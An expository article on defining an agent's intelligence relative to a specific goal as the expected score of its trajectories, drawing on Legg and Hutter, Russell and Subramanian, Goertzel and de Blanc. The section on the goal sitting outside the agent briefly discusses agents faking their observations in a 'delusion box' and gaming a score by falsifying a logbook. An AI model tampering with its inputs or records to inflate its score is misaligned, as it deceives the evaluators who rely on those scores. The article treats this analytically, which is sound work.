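# Measuring an agent's intelligence relative to specific goals

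## What do agent, environment and goal mean here?

An agent's intelligence relative to a specific goal is a number that measures how well the agent does at that goal. An evaluator chooses the goal, writes it as a rule that scores every possible run of the agent between 0 and 1, and calculates the score the agent would get on average. A chess program might score near 1 for winning at chess and near 0 for sorting the mail.

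Measuring intelligence relative to specific goals is a topic in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what it takes for a system to pursue goals. This notion of intelligence is narrower than what most people mean by the word. The best-known formal work on the broader notion is *Universal Intelligence*, by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007). They looked for what psychologists' definitions of intelligence had in common and arrived at this summary: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments." By that standard, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has very little intelligence because it can only play chess, though it has a great deal relative to the single goal of winning at chess.

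Agents and environments are fairly easy to pin down. Goals give more trouble, because different authors put them in different places.

### Action and observation

An agent is any system that acts based on what it observes, and its environment is everything it affects and observes. The agent acts, the environment changes, and the agent observes some part of the result and acts again. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which systems learn by trial and error, relies on this model. Control theory uses the same model with different terms.

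Legg and Hutter illustrate it with a guessing game. In each round someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before the coins settle the player guesses how many heads will come up: 0, 1 or 2. A right guess wins both coins and a wrong guess wins nothing. The player is the agent, the guess is the action, and the observation is how the coins land. The coins, the person tossing them and the rule for paying out all belong to the environment. (In chess the opponent would belong to it too.)

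The agent's policy, written π, is its rule for choosing the next action. Given everything that has happened so far, it assigns a probability to each available action. "Always guess 1" is a deterministic policy because it puts all the probability on a single action every time. Another policy is "guess 1 until the results look lopsided, then switch to whichever number has come up most often". A player who follows that policy learns from experience, but the policy itself doesn't change, because it already specifies how later guesses depend on earlier results. This can confuse people who know machine learning, where researchers often describe training as changing a policy.

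A policy describes an agent's behaviour but not what produces it. Legg and Hutter allow π to be an algorithm, or a human pushing buttons on a keyboard. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, distinguish the program inside an agent from the actions it produces when run on a particular machine. The difference matters for slow programs. If a chess program needs a thousand years to find the best move, its policy under tournament rules is to make no move and lose on time.

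The environment, written μ, gives the probability of each possible next observation after any sequence of actions and observations, much as a policy does for actions. With two fair coins, the probabilities are 1/4 for no heads, 1/2 for one head and 1/4 for two heads, whatever the player has guessed. Biased coins give a different μ. In most interesting environments, earlier events affect later observations, and the agent may be unable to see much of the environment. Russell and Subramanian model this by giving the environment an internal state, a rule for how actions change that state, and a filter that determines what the agent observes of it.

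### Trajectories and expected values

A trajectory (or history), written h, is the complete record of one run, a₁o₁a₂o₂…, where each a is an action and each o is an observation. Legg and Hutter let the environment move first, so their records begin with an observation, an unimportant difference. If the evaluator cares about something the agent never observes, the record has to include that too. For instance, Russell and Subramanian score the environment's sequence of states, including the parts hidden from the agent.

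Together, a policy and an environment fix how likely every trajectory is. Suppose the coins are fair and a player guesses 1 with probability 0.8 and 2 with probability 0.2, in every round. The trajectory "guess 1, see one head, guess 2, see no heads" then has probability 0.8 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.02. The general pattern is a product in which the agent and the environment contribute alternate terms:

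P(h) = π(a₁) · μ(o₁ | a₁) · π(a₂ | a₁o₁) · μ(o₂ | a₁o₁a₂) · …

The upright bar means "given", so μ(o₁ | a₁) is the probability of the first observation given the first action.

The expected value of a quantity is its average over all possible trajectories, with each trajectory weighted by its probability. For example, over two rounds with fair coins, a player who always guesses 1 wins nothing with probability 1/4, $1 with probability 1/2 and $2 with probability 1/4. The expected winnings are therefore 0 × 1/4 + 1 × 1/2 + 2 × 1/4 = $1. A player who always guesses 2 is right only a quarter of the time, so the expected winnings are 0 × 9/16 + 1 × 6/16 + 2 × 1/16 = $0.50. The name is a little misleading, because the expected value may not be a possible result, and no player can win exactly $0.50 in this game.

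### Three places to put a goal

So far, the coin game has a goal only in the loose sense that people like money. To measure how well an agent does, we first have to decide what counts as doing well. That standard can come from the agent itself, from a signal in the environment, or from an outside evaluator.

A goal inside the agent is closest to everyday usage, because people have aims and act on them. In theoretical work, such a goal is usually a utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes that the agent uses to choose its actions. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) describes an agent whose motivation is a function from histories to numbers between 0 and 1. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) applies a similar idea to AIXI, Hutter's theoretical agent, which no computer could run exactly. AIXI normally tries to collect rewards from its environment.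 If a utility function over whole histories replaces these rewards, the environment needs to supply only observations.

Legg and Hutter considered building the goal into the agent but decided against it, because doing so limits each agent to one goal. They wanted a way to tell an agent its goal. Humans can use language for this, but a definition meant for every possible machine cannot assume that the machine understands language. Explaining a task to a dog doesn't work very well either, but giving it treats does. So Legg and Hutter added a reward, a number between 0 and 1 that accompanies every observation and indicates how good the agent's current situation is.

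In a narrow sense, every agent then has the same goal, which is to collect as much reward as possible. In a broader sense the goal varies, because one environment may give reward for winning a game and another for solving a puzzle. In the coin game the reward is the dollar. Legg and Hutter mention a drawback of this approach when they discuss animal experiments. An animal that does badly may be poor at the task or may never have worked out what the task was, and the experimenter can't tell which from the result alone.

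The remaining option is for the evaluator to define the goal as a function, G, that takes in a complete trajectory and returns a number from 0 to 1. The agent need not know that G exists. Russell and Subramanian take a similar approach. Their utility function is "external to the agent and its environment" and defines the problem that the agent's designer has to solve. Some agents may contain a representation of this function, but they don't need one.

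*GRIMGEP* (2020) describes software that learns to reach goals presented as images. The experimenters score each attempt by how closely the objects visible in the final scene match those in the goal image. The software aims at the goal image, but it has no access to the scoring function during training and isn't told which goals the experimenters will use in the test.

From here on, "goal" means a goal of this external kind, and an agent's goal-specific score is the expected value of G(h) when policy π runs in environment μ. A single game can contain all three sorts of goal, and they may differ. For example, a player might secretly want to lose a game that rewards correct guesses, while an evaluator counts only how often the player guesses 0. The player's score is then the expected value of the evaluator's count.

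### Why keep the goal out of the environment?

Legg and Hutter's one-sentence definition mentions goals and environments separately, but their formula for general intelligence has symbols only for the agent and the environment. They describe the goal as implicit in the environment, because the environment determines when the agent gets its reward. To test an agent on a different goal, one has to specify a different environment.

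Legg and Hutter also make the agent's time preference part of the environment. An evaluator who adds up rewards must normally decide how much a reward today is worth compared with one much later. They avoid this decision by allowing only environments whose rewards never total more than 1, and they treat those rewards as already adjusted for timing.

Convenience was the main reason for this arrangement. *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2006), an earlier and shorter paper, discusses the problem. A game's rules can naturally include a reward, but the idea looks odd when the environment is the universe, which has no built-in reward for particular agents. Reward is an interpretation that somebody or something places on the state of the world. If reward were part of the agent instead, an agent with complete control over its rewards could give itself the maximum for ever,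 and the measure would become meaningless. Legg and Hutter conclude that the most accurate framework would have an agent, an environment and a separate goal system, but they include the goal in the environment because that is good enough for their purposes.

That convention is still in use twenty years later. In *From AGI to ASI* (2026), Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, including Legg and Hutter, define an environment as a combination of dynamics (how the world changes and what the agent perceives of it) and a reward function.

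Other authors separate the goal from the environment. Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, defines a task as an environment paired with a function that scores the complete history of a run. If the environment emits rewards, Majumdar treats them as part of the agent's observations, separate from the scoring function.

The separation is useful in practice because the same surroundings can be used to test many goals. Take two rounds of the coin game with fair coins, and two goal functions. One gives the share of guesses that are right. The other gives 1 if the player's two guesses differ, and 0 if they are the same. A player who always guesses 1 averages 1/2 on right guesses and 0 on different guesses. A player who guesses 1 and then 2 averages 3/8 on right guesses and 1 on different guesses. The ranking of the players flips between the two goals, and the evaluator could work out both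 results from the same recorded games. Under Legg and Hutter's convention, these would be two environments with different rewards, and the player might notice the difference and start playing differently.

For runs of a fixed length, the two conventions are partly interchangeable. Any G can become a reward if the environment gives the agent a single reward of G(h) after its last action. Likewise, any rewards that never total more than 1 can become a G that adds them up. The more important difference is that the agent can learn from rewards it receives during a run, but not from a function that only the evaluator has.

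A drawback of keeping G outside the environment is that a policy that receives no information about G cannot adapt to it, so switching to a new G changes the score but not the behaviour. To test whether an agent can follow instructions, an evaluator has to put them into the environment, for example as text that the agent observes at the start. Two different instructions then make two slightly different environments, even if everything else is the same.

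### Notation and Kolmogorov complexity

Notation varies between authors. Legg and Hutter use π for the agent and μ for the environment, as does *Agents and Devices* (2018), a work on inferring from a system's behaviour whether it is pursuing a goal. Majumdar uses A for the agent, E for the environment and U for the scoring function. Below, π is the policy, μ the environment, h the trajectory and G the evaluator's goal function.

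K stands for Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given object on a chosen reference computer. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print 0 in a loop, while a random string of the same length almost certainly has no program much shorter than itself. Switching to a different reference computer can raise K by no more than a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that makes the new machine imitate the old one. Legg and Hutter's measure of general intelligence uses K to give simpler environments more weight. No algorithm can compute K for every object, so anyone who uses it in practice has to approximate it.

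## How is an agent's intelligence at a single goal defined?

Written out as a sum, an agent's goal-specific score is

score(π; G, μ) = E[G(h)] = Σ P(h) · G(h)

The agent's score is the sum, over every possible trajectory, of the trajectory's probability multiplied by its mark from the goal function. (If the possible trajectories form a continuous range, an integral replaces the sum.) A score of 1 means the agent is certain to achieve the goal in full, and a score of 0 means it is certain to achieve none of it. Scores in between are harder to interpret, because an agent could score 0.7 by getting full marks on 70% of its runs and nothing on the rest, or by getting 0.7 every time.

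### A parcel and two roads

A courier has one parcel to deliver and can take either of two roads. On the short road, the parcel arrives after one hour with probability 0.7 and otherwise never arrives. On the long road, it always arrives after two hours. The courier picks a road once and can't turn back.

The courier is the agent, the choice of road is the only action, and the only observation is whether and when the parcel arrives. The three possible trajectories are taking the short road and delivering in one hour, taking the short road and never delivering, and taking the long road and delivering in two hours.

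The evaluator now has to decide what each of these is worth. Goal 1 is only to get the parcel there, so it gives 1 for any delivery and 0 for none. Goal 2 suits a customer in a hurry, so it gives 1 for a delivery after one hour, 0.6 after two hours and 0 for no delivery.

On both goals, a courier who always takes the short road has a 0.7 chance of a run worth 1 and a 0.3 chance of a run worth 0, so the score is 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.7. A courier who always takes the long road has only one possible run, which is worth 1 on Goal 1 and 0.6 on Goal 2.

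| Policy | Score on Goal 1 | Score on Goal 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Always short | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| Always long | 1 | 0.6 |

The long-road courier is better at Goal 1 and the short-road courier is better at Goal 2, so which one is more intelligent depends on the goal. A courier who tosses a fair coin to choose the road scores halfway between the two, with 0.85 on Goal 1 and 0.65 on Goal 2.

The ranking on Goal 2 depends on the evaluator's choice to value a two-hour delivery at 0.6. If the value were 0.8, the long road would rank first on both goals.

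*Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* objects to scoring every agent by one fixed utility function, and gives the example of a machine that makes as many paperclips as it can. It would be silly to call that machine stupid because it produces so few staples. A staple score is a good measure of how well the machine makes staples, but it is a mistake to treat it as a measure of the machine's intelligence in general.

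### Scoring a run piece by piece

Both parcel goals score the finished run as a whole. For longer runs, it is often easier to score the pieces and add them up. Jason Brown, a computer science PhD student at Cambridge, takes this approach in an essay on quantifying general intelligence, first published in June 2022. He defines a goal as a function that gives a value to each point in a run, depending on how well the agent is doing at that point. The agent's "specific intelligence" at that goal is the expected total of these values.

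The points lie along what the essay calls prime dimensions, the most obvious of which is time. For a system that answers a batch of test questions, the prime dimension is the list of questions. A system that plays a game repeatedly has two prime dimensions, the number of the game and the time within it. An agent has no direct control over where it is along a prime dimension; a chess program, for example, can't choose what time it is.

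An image classifier is a simple case. It looks at a picture and gives a probability to each class the picture might belong to, such as cat or dog. One possible goal function over N pictures is

G = (1/N) · Σ y(xᵢ)

where y(xᵢ) is the probability that the classifier gave to the correct class of picture i. If it gives the correct classes 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 on three pictures, it scores 0.6. Its answers have no effect on which picture comes next, so the trajectory is really just a stack of separate tests.

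Another reasonable way to score the same answers is to count the share of pictures on which the correct class got the highest probability. Suppose there are only two classes, and one classifier gives the correct class a probability of 0.51 on all three pictures, while another gives it 0.99, 0.99 and 0.4. The second classifier gives the correct class a higher probability on average (about 0.79 against 0.51), but the first ranks the correct class highest on a larger share of the pictures (1 against about 0.67). "Classify the pictures well" therefore describes at least two goals, which rank the classifiers differently.

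The essay's other game-like example is a bot that plays Pong, a table tennis video game. Its goal function is (1/N) · Σ wᵢ, where wᵢ is 1 if the bot wins game i, by any margin, and 0 if it loses. Here the agent's actions do affect what it sees next, because its paddle's position determines where the ball goes. The arithmetic is still easy because the expected value of a sum is always the sum of the expected values, even if one game affects the next. A bot that learns as it plays might win its first three games with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8. Its score over those games is 0.5, but it would be 0.8 if the evaluator's goal counted only the third game. So the goal function also determines whether losses during learning lower the agent's score.

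For goals that accumulate continuously, an integral serves the same purpose. A thermostat's goal might be measured by the share of a day that a room spends within one degree of 20 °C. If the room is in that range for 18 hours out of 24, the thermostat scores 0.75.

Valuing each piece of a trajectory separately and adding up the values works for many goals, but not all. Suppose the goal in the coin game is for a player's two guesses to differ, and the player guesses only 1 or 2. The runs 1-then-1 and 2-then-2 should total 0 each, for a combined total of 0, while 1-then-2 and 2-then-1 should total 1 each, for a combined total of 2. But both pairs of runs contain the same four pieces (a 1 and a 2 in the first round, a 1 and a 2 in the second), so their combined totals must be equal. One solution is to let the value in round two depend on a record of round one. Another is to define G on the complete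 trajectory from the start, which is why E[G(h)] is the more convenient general form.

### What it means for the goal to be outside the agent

This approach models agents as having no goals of their own, which is not a claim about their psychology. Even a weather vane can count as an agent, with the goal of pointing into the wind, if somebody finds it useful to treat it as one.

The rule is this liberal because the definition should not favour any particular way of building an intelligent system. If the score depended on the agent's own goal, an evaluator would first have to find that goal, which may be possible for a program with a utility function written into its code but is much harder for a dog or a large neural network. With an external goal function, the evaluator needs only a record of what happened.

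A person's score can mislead because people have their own goals, whether or not the evaluator models them. Someone who finds Pong boring may play badly on purpose to end the game sooner. The low score correctly describes how that person plays, but it underestimates how well they could play. Anyone using the score as evidence of a person's ability has to choose goals that don't conflict much with what the person already wants.

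The agent can neither see nor alter the goal function. Being unable to alter it prevents the crudest kind of cheating, in which an agent edits the rule that scores it, but the agent can still tamper with whatever the evaluator feeds into the rule. *Model-based Utility Functions* discusses Ring and Orseau's thought experiment about a delusion box, a device that lets an agent change its own observations before it receives them. Ring and Orseau argued that three of the four kinds of agent they considered would choose to use it, including a reward-seeking agent and a goal-seeking agent. These agents judge success by their observations, and faking a good observation can be easier than bringing about a good situation.

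An outside evaluator who scores runs using the agent's observations would be fooled in the same way. If the parcel goals were scored from the courier's own logbook, a courier could score 1 on both by writing "arrived after one hour" without delivering the parcel. G should therefore use a record of what happened at the customer's door.

The evaluator also has some choice about what counts as the agent. Consider a classifier that learned to tell cats from dogs from ten thousand labelled photographs. The agent could be the finished classifier, whose training ended before the run began, or the learning algorithm, in which case the run includes the training and the labelled photographs are part of the environment. The two agents may give identical answers on the test pictures and so get identical scores. But if the evaluator changes the task to judging whether each photograph was taken indoors,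 and changes the labels to match, the learning algorithm can adapt while the finished classifier will go on sorting cats from dogs. An evaluator who reports a score should therefore say which of the two was the agent.

### Averaging over possible environments

The idea of scoring behaviour from outside is much older than the phrase "specific intelligence". Russell and Subramanian had most of it in 1995. They write the value of an agent as

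V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

Here f is the agent's policy, E is the environment, effects(f, E) is the history of the environment's states as the agent acts in it, and U is the utility of that history. U has the same role as G, but it can be any real number, so it has no built-in maximum that would count as perfect.

This formula has no expected value in it because Russell and Subramanian keep their agents and environments free of chance, which simplifies the presentation. A given agent in a given environment then produces exactly one history. Uncertainty comes in because the designer may not know which environment the agent will face. In that case the designer gives each possible environment a probability p(E), and the agent's value is the average:

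V(f, **E**) = Σ p(E) · V(f, E)

The bold **E** stands for the whole set of environments.

The parcel example fits this form if we replace the unreliable short road with two possible worlds. The short road is open in the first, which has probability 0.7, and closed in the second, which has probability 0.3. On Goal 1 the short-road courier gets 1 in the first world and 0 in the second, so its average is 0.7, as before. In general, a set of chance-free environments with probabilities attached is equivalent to a single environment that makes one random draw at the start and doesn't tell the agent the result. The score is the same whether the road is truly random or the evaluator just doesn't know if it is open.

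In Russell and Subramanian's example, an agent must decide before an unknown deadline. Its program runs three decision rules in order. The first takes 2 seconds and recommends an action worth 0.2, the second takes 5 seconds and recommends one worth 0.5, and the third takes 7 seconds and recommends one worth 0.7. When the deadline comes, the agent acts on the best recommendation it has. The deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the first 10 seconds, and each possible deadline counts as a separate environment.

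If the deadline falls in the first 2 seconds (probability 0.2), the agent has no recommendation and gets 0. If it falls between 2 and 7 seconds (probability 0.5), the agent gets 0.2, and if it falls between 7 and 10 seconds (probability 0.3), the agent gets 0.5. The average is 0.2 × 0 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25.

The third rule contributes nothing to this total, because the program would need 14 seconds to finish it. Running the third rule alone doesn't help either, because it would finish after 7 seconds and average 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, even though it makes the best decisions. But if the deadline were known to be at 8 seconds, the third rule alone would score 0.7 and the three-rule program only 0.5. So the ranking of two programs can reverse without any change in the goal, because the evaluator expects different environments.

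Russell and Subramanian represent a deadline mostly in the utility function rather than in the environment. Acting after the deadline has no effect on utility, and the timing of any earlier action doesn't matter. They treat delay similarly, as a fixed loss of utility per unit of time. Goal 2 looks like this kind of goal, with a loss of 0.4 per hour, since it gives 1 after one hour and 0.6 after two. A three-hour delivery would then be worth 0.2. A four-hour delivery would be worth −0.2, which is below the minimum, so the loss has to stop somewhere. Russell and Subramanian likewise say that, in general, a constant rate of loss is a useful approximation over short periods but can't continue for ever.

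### A utility function inside the agent

The utility function in *Model-based Utility Functions* looks almost the same as G, but the agent uses it to choose its actions. At each step, the agent predicts what might follow each possible action and takes the one with the highest expected total utility, counting later utility for less. One version of this agent pursues a goal that it can reach only once. It gets utility 1 at the step when it reaches the goal and 0 at every other step. Each step of delay halves the value, so reaching the goal three steps from now is worth 1/8.

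The agent calculates these expected values using its own beliefs about the environment, while the goal-specific score uses the actual μ, or the evaluator's best account of it, so the two can differ a lot. Suppose a courier who has adopted Goal 2 is sure that the short road always works. This courier takes the short road, expecting 1 but scoring 0.7. A more pessimistic courier, who thinks the short road works only half the time, would expect 0.5 from it and take the long road for 0.6. Both make the best choice given their beliefs, but the overconfident courier scores higher because the mistaken belief happens to lead to the right road.

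An agent's estimate of its own success therefore can't substitute for the score. An agent can also have exactly the goal the evaluator has in mind, reason perfectly from its beliefs, and still do badly because those beliefs are wrong.

### Giving the agent its goal

Goertzel (2010), in *Toward a Formal Characterization of Real-World General Intelligence*, separated goals from environments as part of a broader measure of general intelligence. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, restates the definitions. A goal is a function that turns the history so far into a reward. At each step the agent receives an observation, a goal and a reward, and the goal determines how large the reward is. If the agent has the same goal g throughout an interval T from time t₁ to time t₂, its expected goal-achievement is the expected sum of its rewards over that interval:

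V(π; μ, g, T) = E[r(t₁) + … + r(t₂)]

Unlike the totals that Legg and Hutter allow, this sum can exceed 1 unless the goal keeps the individual rewards small.

Goertzel adds a rule for choosing the interval. For each combination of goal and environment, the rule marks a duration 1 if it makes sense to judge the agent over that duration and 0 if not. In the parcel example, an evaluator who stopped after ninety minutes would give the long-road courier 0 on Goal 1 and the short-road courier 0.7, the reverse of the proper ranking, so any duration under two hours should get a 0. E[G(h)] has no separate rule for this, so the evaluator has to choose a trajectory long enough for the goal.

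Goertzel also proposes dividing an agent's achievement by the computing resources it uses. Goal-specific scores otherwise ignore these resources unless G takes them into account. Division is a rather crude way to include them. An agent that achieves 0.1 with one unit of computing scores higher than an agent that achieves 0.9 with ten units (0.1 against 0.09), but few people who needed the job done would choose the first agent. Goertzel mentions that low resource use could instead be treated as a further objective and balanced against the others.

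Goertzel's agent knows what it is supposed to do, which is the bigger difference from the external definition. Russell and Subramanian leave this knowledge to the designer, and in Brown's approach the agent has no access to the goal.

Knowing the goal can matter even in the small parcel problem. A courier who receives the goal before setting off can take the long road for Goal 1 and the short road for Goal 2, scoring 1 and 0.7, the best possible result on each. A courier who doesn't know the goal must use one policy for both and can't get both scores, because scoring 1 on Goal 1 requires always taking the long road and scoring 0.7 on Goal 2 requires always taking the short one. Expected goal-achievement therefore measures something closer to the ability to carry out an assignment, while the external score measures how well a fixed policy happens to serve a goal.

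Rewards wouldn't help with a single delivery, because the courier gets the reward after choosing the road. Over a hundred deliveries, they would help a great deal. Even a courier who couldn't understand the goal might try both roads and notice which one brought more reward.

Under the external definition, instructions placed in the environment can mostly replace the goal that the agent receives in Goertzel's set-up. They also let the evaluator describe one goal and score the agent by another, which Goertzel's set-up excludes because the reward there always follows from the goal the agent receives. For example, the evaluator can give the courier a note that describes Goal 1 and score the run by Goal 2. A courier who follows the note takes the long road and scores 0.6, while one who works out that the customer is in a hurry and ignores the note scores 0.7.

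## What must a function satisfy to serve as a goal?

A goal function has to give every run a score from 0 to 1, and the evaluator has to be able to average those scores. Most goals people would think of meet these conditions. Exceptions usually involve runs with no fixed end or achievements with no fixed limit.

### Measurability and convergence

An expected value weights each score by its probability, so the probability that the agent scores above 0.5, or above any other number, must be defined. A function that meets this condition is called measurable. If the evaluator can list the possible trajectories, as in the parcel example, every function is measurable. Exceptions arise only when runs are endless or record continuous quantities such as position.

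One exception is a function G that scores endless series of fair coin tosses but has no expected value. To define G, we sort all possible series into families, where two series share a family if they differ in only finitely many tosses, and pick one member of each family as its head. G is 1 if a series differs from its family head in an even number of tosses, and 0 if the number is odd. Changing any single toss switches the score, so however many tosses we have seen, the chance of a 1 should still be one half. But if the event that G is 1 had a probability, our estimate would have to approach 0 or 1 as we saw more tosses. The event therefore has no probability, so G's expected value is undefined.

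Nobody can write down a rule for picking the head of each family, and the proof that such a choice exists relies on the axiom of choice. Any function that an evaluator could program is measurable, so requiring measurability excludes nothing in practice. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* handles infinite histories by starting from the probabilities of their finite beginnings. These probabilities determine the probability of every event built from those beginnings.

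Convergence is more of a practical concern. Many goals add up a value for each step, and the sum has to converge to a finite number. Suppose a thermostat runs forever and earns 1 for every hour that a room is at the right temperature. A good thermostat and one that is right for only one hour in every hundred both total infinity, so the sum can't rank one above the other. A sum can also fail to converge without growing to infinity. If the values are +1, −1, +1, −1, ..., the running total alternates between 1 and 0.

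Taking the average over time separates the two thermostats, which get 1 and 0.01. However, an average may not settle either. If a thermostat works for one hour, fails for two, works for four, fails for eight and so on, its average keeps swinging between about 1/3 and 2/3. A long-run average is also unaffected by anything that happens in a limited period, so a thermostat that leaves the house freezing for ten years and then works perfectly would still get 1.

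Another option is to compare policies without giving them scores. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling et al., 2022) ranks one policy at least as high as another if, from some step onwards, its expected running total is never lower. The good thermostat then ranks above the bad one even though both totals are infinite. But this approach gives neither thermostat a score, and it can't rank two policies whose expected running totals keep overtaking each other.

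### Unlimited prizes

Even if every run has a finite score, the expected value may be infinite. The classic example is the St Petersburg game, which the mathematician Daniel Bernoulli analysed in 1738. In the version in *Addressing the Subsumption Thesis* (2025), the prize starts at $2 and doubles every time a fair coin lands heads. The game ends at the first tails. The player wins $2 with probability 1/2, $4 with probability 1/4, $8 with probability 1/8 and so on, so the expected prize is

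2 × 1/2 + 4 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + … = ∞

Suppose G is the number of dollars won in a game with infinite expected winnings. Someone who always plays scores infinity, and so does someone who plays with a probability of one in a million and otherwise goes home. If a person tosses a coin to decide whether to be the player or the bank, the expected gains and expected losses are both infinite, so the expected value of G is undefined.

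Bernoulli's solution was to value money by its logarithm, so that each doubling of the prize adds the same utility. The expected utility is then 2 ln 2, or about 1.39, which is also the utility of a guaranteed $4. But this works only because the prizes grow fairly slowly. As *The time resolution of the St. Petersburg paradox* (2010) recounts, Karl Menger pointed out in 1934 that faster-growing prizes bring the problem back. If a game that ends on toss n pays e^(2ⁿ) dollars, the logarithm of the prize is 2ⁿ and the expected utility is infinite again.

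The same construction can give any G with no upper limit an infinite expected value. A run worth at least 2 gets probability 1/2, a run worth at least 4 gets probability 1/4, and so on. *A Resolution of St. Petersburg Paradox* (2021) proves a related result for probabilities that are fixed in advance. If they never increase from one prize to the next, some utility function makes the expected utility grow without limit as the game gets longer.

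A bounded goal avoids these problems. Let G be 1 − 1/w for a player who wins w dollars, and 0 for one who does not play. Always playing then scores 1/2 × 1/2 + 1/4 × 3/4 + 1/8 × 7/8 + … = 2/3, while playing with a probability of one in a million scores two-thirds of a millionth.

Some researchers reject the requirement that utility be bounded. *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) argues that a questionable step in Bernoulli's mathematics misled Menger into thinking only bounded utility functions are permissible. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) argues that the utility of wealth need not be limited if wealth itself is. This is a good point about real casinos. If the bank can pay at most 2²⁰ dollars (about a million), the expected prize in the St Petersburg game is only $21. But this argument helps only an evaluator who knows that the environment has such a limit.

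### De Blanc's theorem

An evaluator who knows very little about the environment might use a universal prior, which gives some probability to every environment that a computer program could simulate. Environments that shorter programs can simulate usually get more probability. AIXI uses a prior of this kind.

Peter de Blanc's *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007) considers an agent that puts a number into an unknown function and whose utility depends on the number it gets back. The agent has tested finitely many inputs, and it gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits the results. De Blanc proved that if the agent's utility function is computable but unbounded, the expected utility of an untested input doesn't converge.

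The proof compares how fast utilities grow with how fast probabilities shrink. Adding one bit to a program might halve its probability, but it can increase the program's output far more than twofold. The largest number that programs up to a given length can print eventually outgrows every computable function of that length. By assumption, the probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. De Blanc used this difference to construct infinitely many hypotheses for which probability times utility has an absolute value of at least 1, and a sum with infinitely many such terms can't converge.

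*Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (de Blanc, 2009) extended the result to agents that act repeatedly and value whole sequences of perceptions. If a computable utility function has no upper limit, the expected utility of every policy is either infinite or undefined. If the function also has no lower limit, the expected utility is always undefined. So the agent can't use expected utility to choose between policies, however much it has already observed.

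The theorem doesn't apply if the agent rules out some computable environments or if its utility depends on something other than its perceptions. An unbounded utility function can also have a finite expected value if it is uncomputable. De Blanc's example is the Kolmogorov complexity of the perception sequence, though this would be a strange goal. De Blanc suggests that "the simplest approach may be to use a bounded utility function."

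In *Can you find any reason why this is not a counterexample?*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong, one participant challenges the 2007 theorem with a counterexample that involves choosing which functions count as possible. Another replies that the theorem doesn't allow this choice, because every computable function that fits the data must have a positive probability.

De Blanc's result doesn't apply to a goal-specific score in a known environment, because the score uses the actual μ and not a universal prior. The result matters if an evaluator averages over possible environments, as Russell and Subramanian do, and isn't willing to rule any out.

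### Do bounds make large achievements count for too little?

If a score can't exceed 1, an agent that has already done very well has little left to gain. Suppose an evaluator scores a medical programme by n/(n + 1,000), where n is the number of lives it saves. Saving a million people scores 0.999001 and saving a billion scores 0.999999. A programme with a 99.9% chance of saving a billion people and a 0.1% chance of saving nobody has an expected score of 0.998999, so it ranks below one that is certain to save a million, which few people would agree with.

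This problem is largely due to the formula. The world's population is finite, so the evaluator could instead divide the number of lives saved by the population. Every life then counts equally, and the programme that might save a billion people scores much higher. The same method works whenever there is a largest possible achievement. The only drawback is that ordinary achievements get very small scores, which is inconvenient but doesn't affect the ranking.

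If achievements have no maximum, any bounded score that always rewards doing better has to flatten out somewhere, and the objection is harder to answer. But unbounded scores have strange consequences too. *Expected Qualitative Utility Maximization* summarises the game theorist Robert Aumann's argument that if utility has no limit, then for any chance of winning, however small, some prize is good enough that a person should give up a long and happy life for that chance, even if losing would be terrible. The paper allows infinite utilities and avoids this conclusion by giving the long and happy life an infinite value, so that no prize is infinitely better.

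The objection therefore gives some reason to doubt bounded functions as a theory of what people should value, but less reason to doubt them as a measure of performance, because an evaluator can usually identify the best realistic result and assign it a value of 1.

### Repairing the weather vane

The essay that introduced "specific intelligence" requires a goal's total over a run to converge and to lie between 0 and 1. One of its own examples, a weather vane with the goal of pointing into the wind as fast as possible, breaks this rule. The most natural reading of its formula for the value at time t is

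1/(k·e^(kt)) · cos(θ_wind − θ_vane)

where the two θs are the directions of the wind and the vane, and k is a positive number that the evaluator chooses. The cosine is 1 when the vane points straight into the wind, 0 when it is at right angles to the wind and −1 when it points the wrong way.

A vane that always points the wrong way therefore gets a negative total. The total can also exceed the upper limit, because the weight 1/(k·e^(kt)) adds up to 1/k² over all time. With k = 1, scores run from −1 to 1, but with k = 0.5 a perfect vane scores 4. If we read the formula as (1/k)·e^(kt) times the cosine, the weight grows without limit and a perfect vane's total is infinite.

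Two changes fix the formula. Adding 1 to the cosine and halving the result gives a number between 0 and 1, and the weight k·e^(−kt) adds up to exactly 1. The repaired goal is

G = ∫ k·e^(−kt) · (1 + cos(θ_wind − θ_vane))/2 dt

with the integral running from t = 0 to infinity. A perfect vane scores 1 and a vane that always points the wrong way scores 0. If the wind blows equally often from every direction throughout the run, a vane that has rusted solid scores 0.5 on average, so half marks on this goal are nothing to be proud of.

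### Time scales and discounting

The weight k·e^(−kt) makes early performance count for more than late performance, which economists and computer scientists call discounting. The value of k must be given with a unit of time. When k is 1, 63% of the weight falls on the first second if the unit is seconds, or on the first day if it is days.

The choice of k can decide which agent ranks higher. Suppose one weather vane points straight into the wind for ten minutes and then jams facing the wrong way. Another faces the wrong way for one minute and then points straight into the wind from then on.

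| Discount rate | Vane that jams after ten minutes | Vane that starts a minute late |
| --- | --- | --- |
| k = 1 per minute | 0.99995 | 0.37 |
| k = 0.01 per minute | 0.10 | 0.99 |

Any buyer would want the second weather vane. The essay leaves k as a free parameter, so its goal of pointing into the wind "as fast as possible" is a family of goals, and which vane is best can depend on the value of k.

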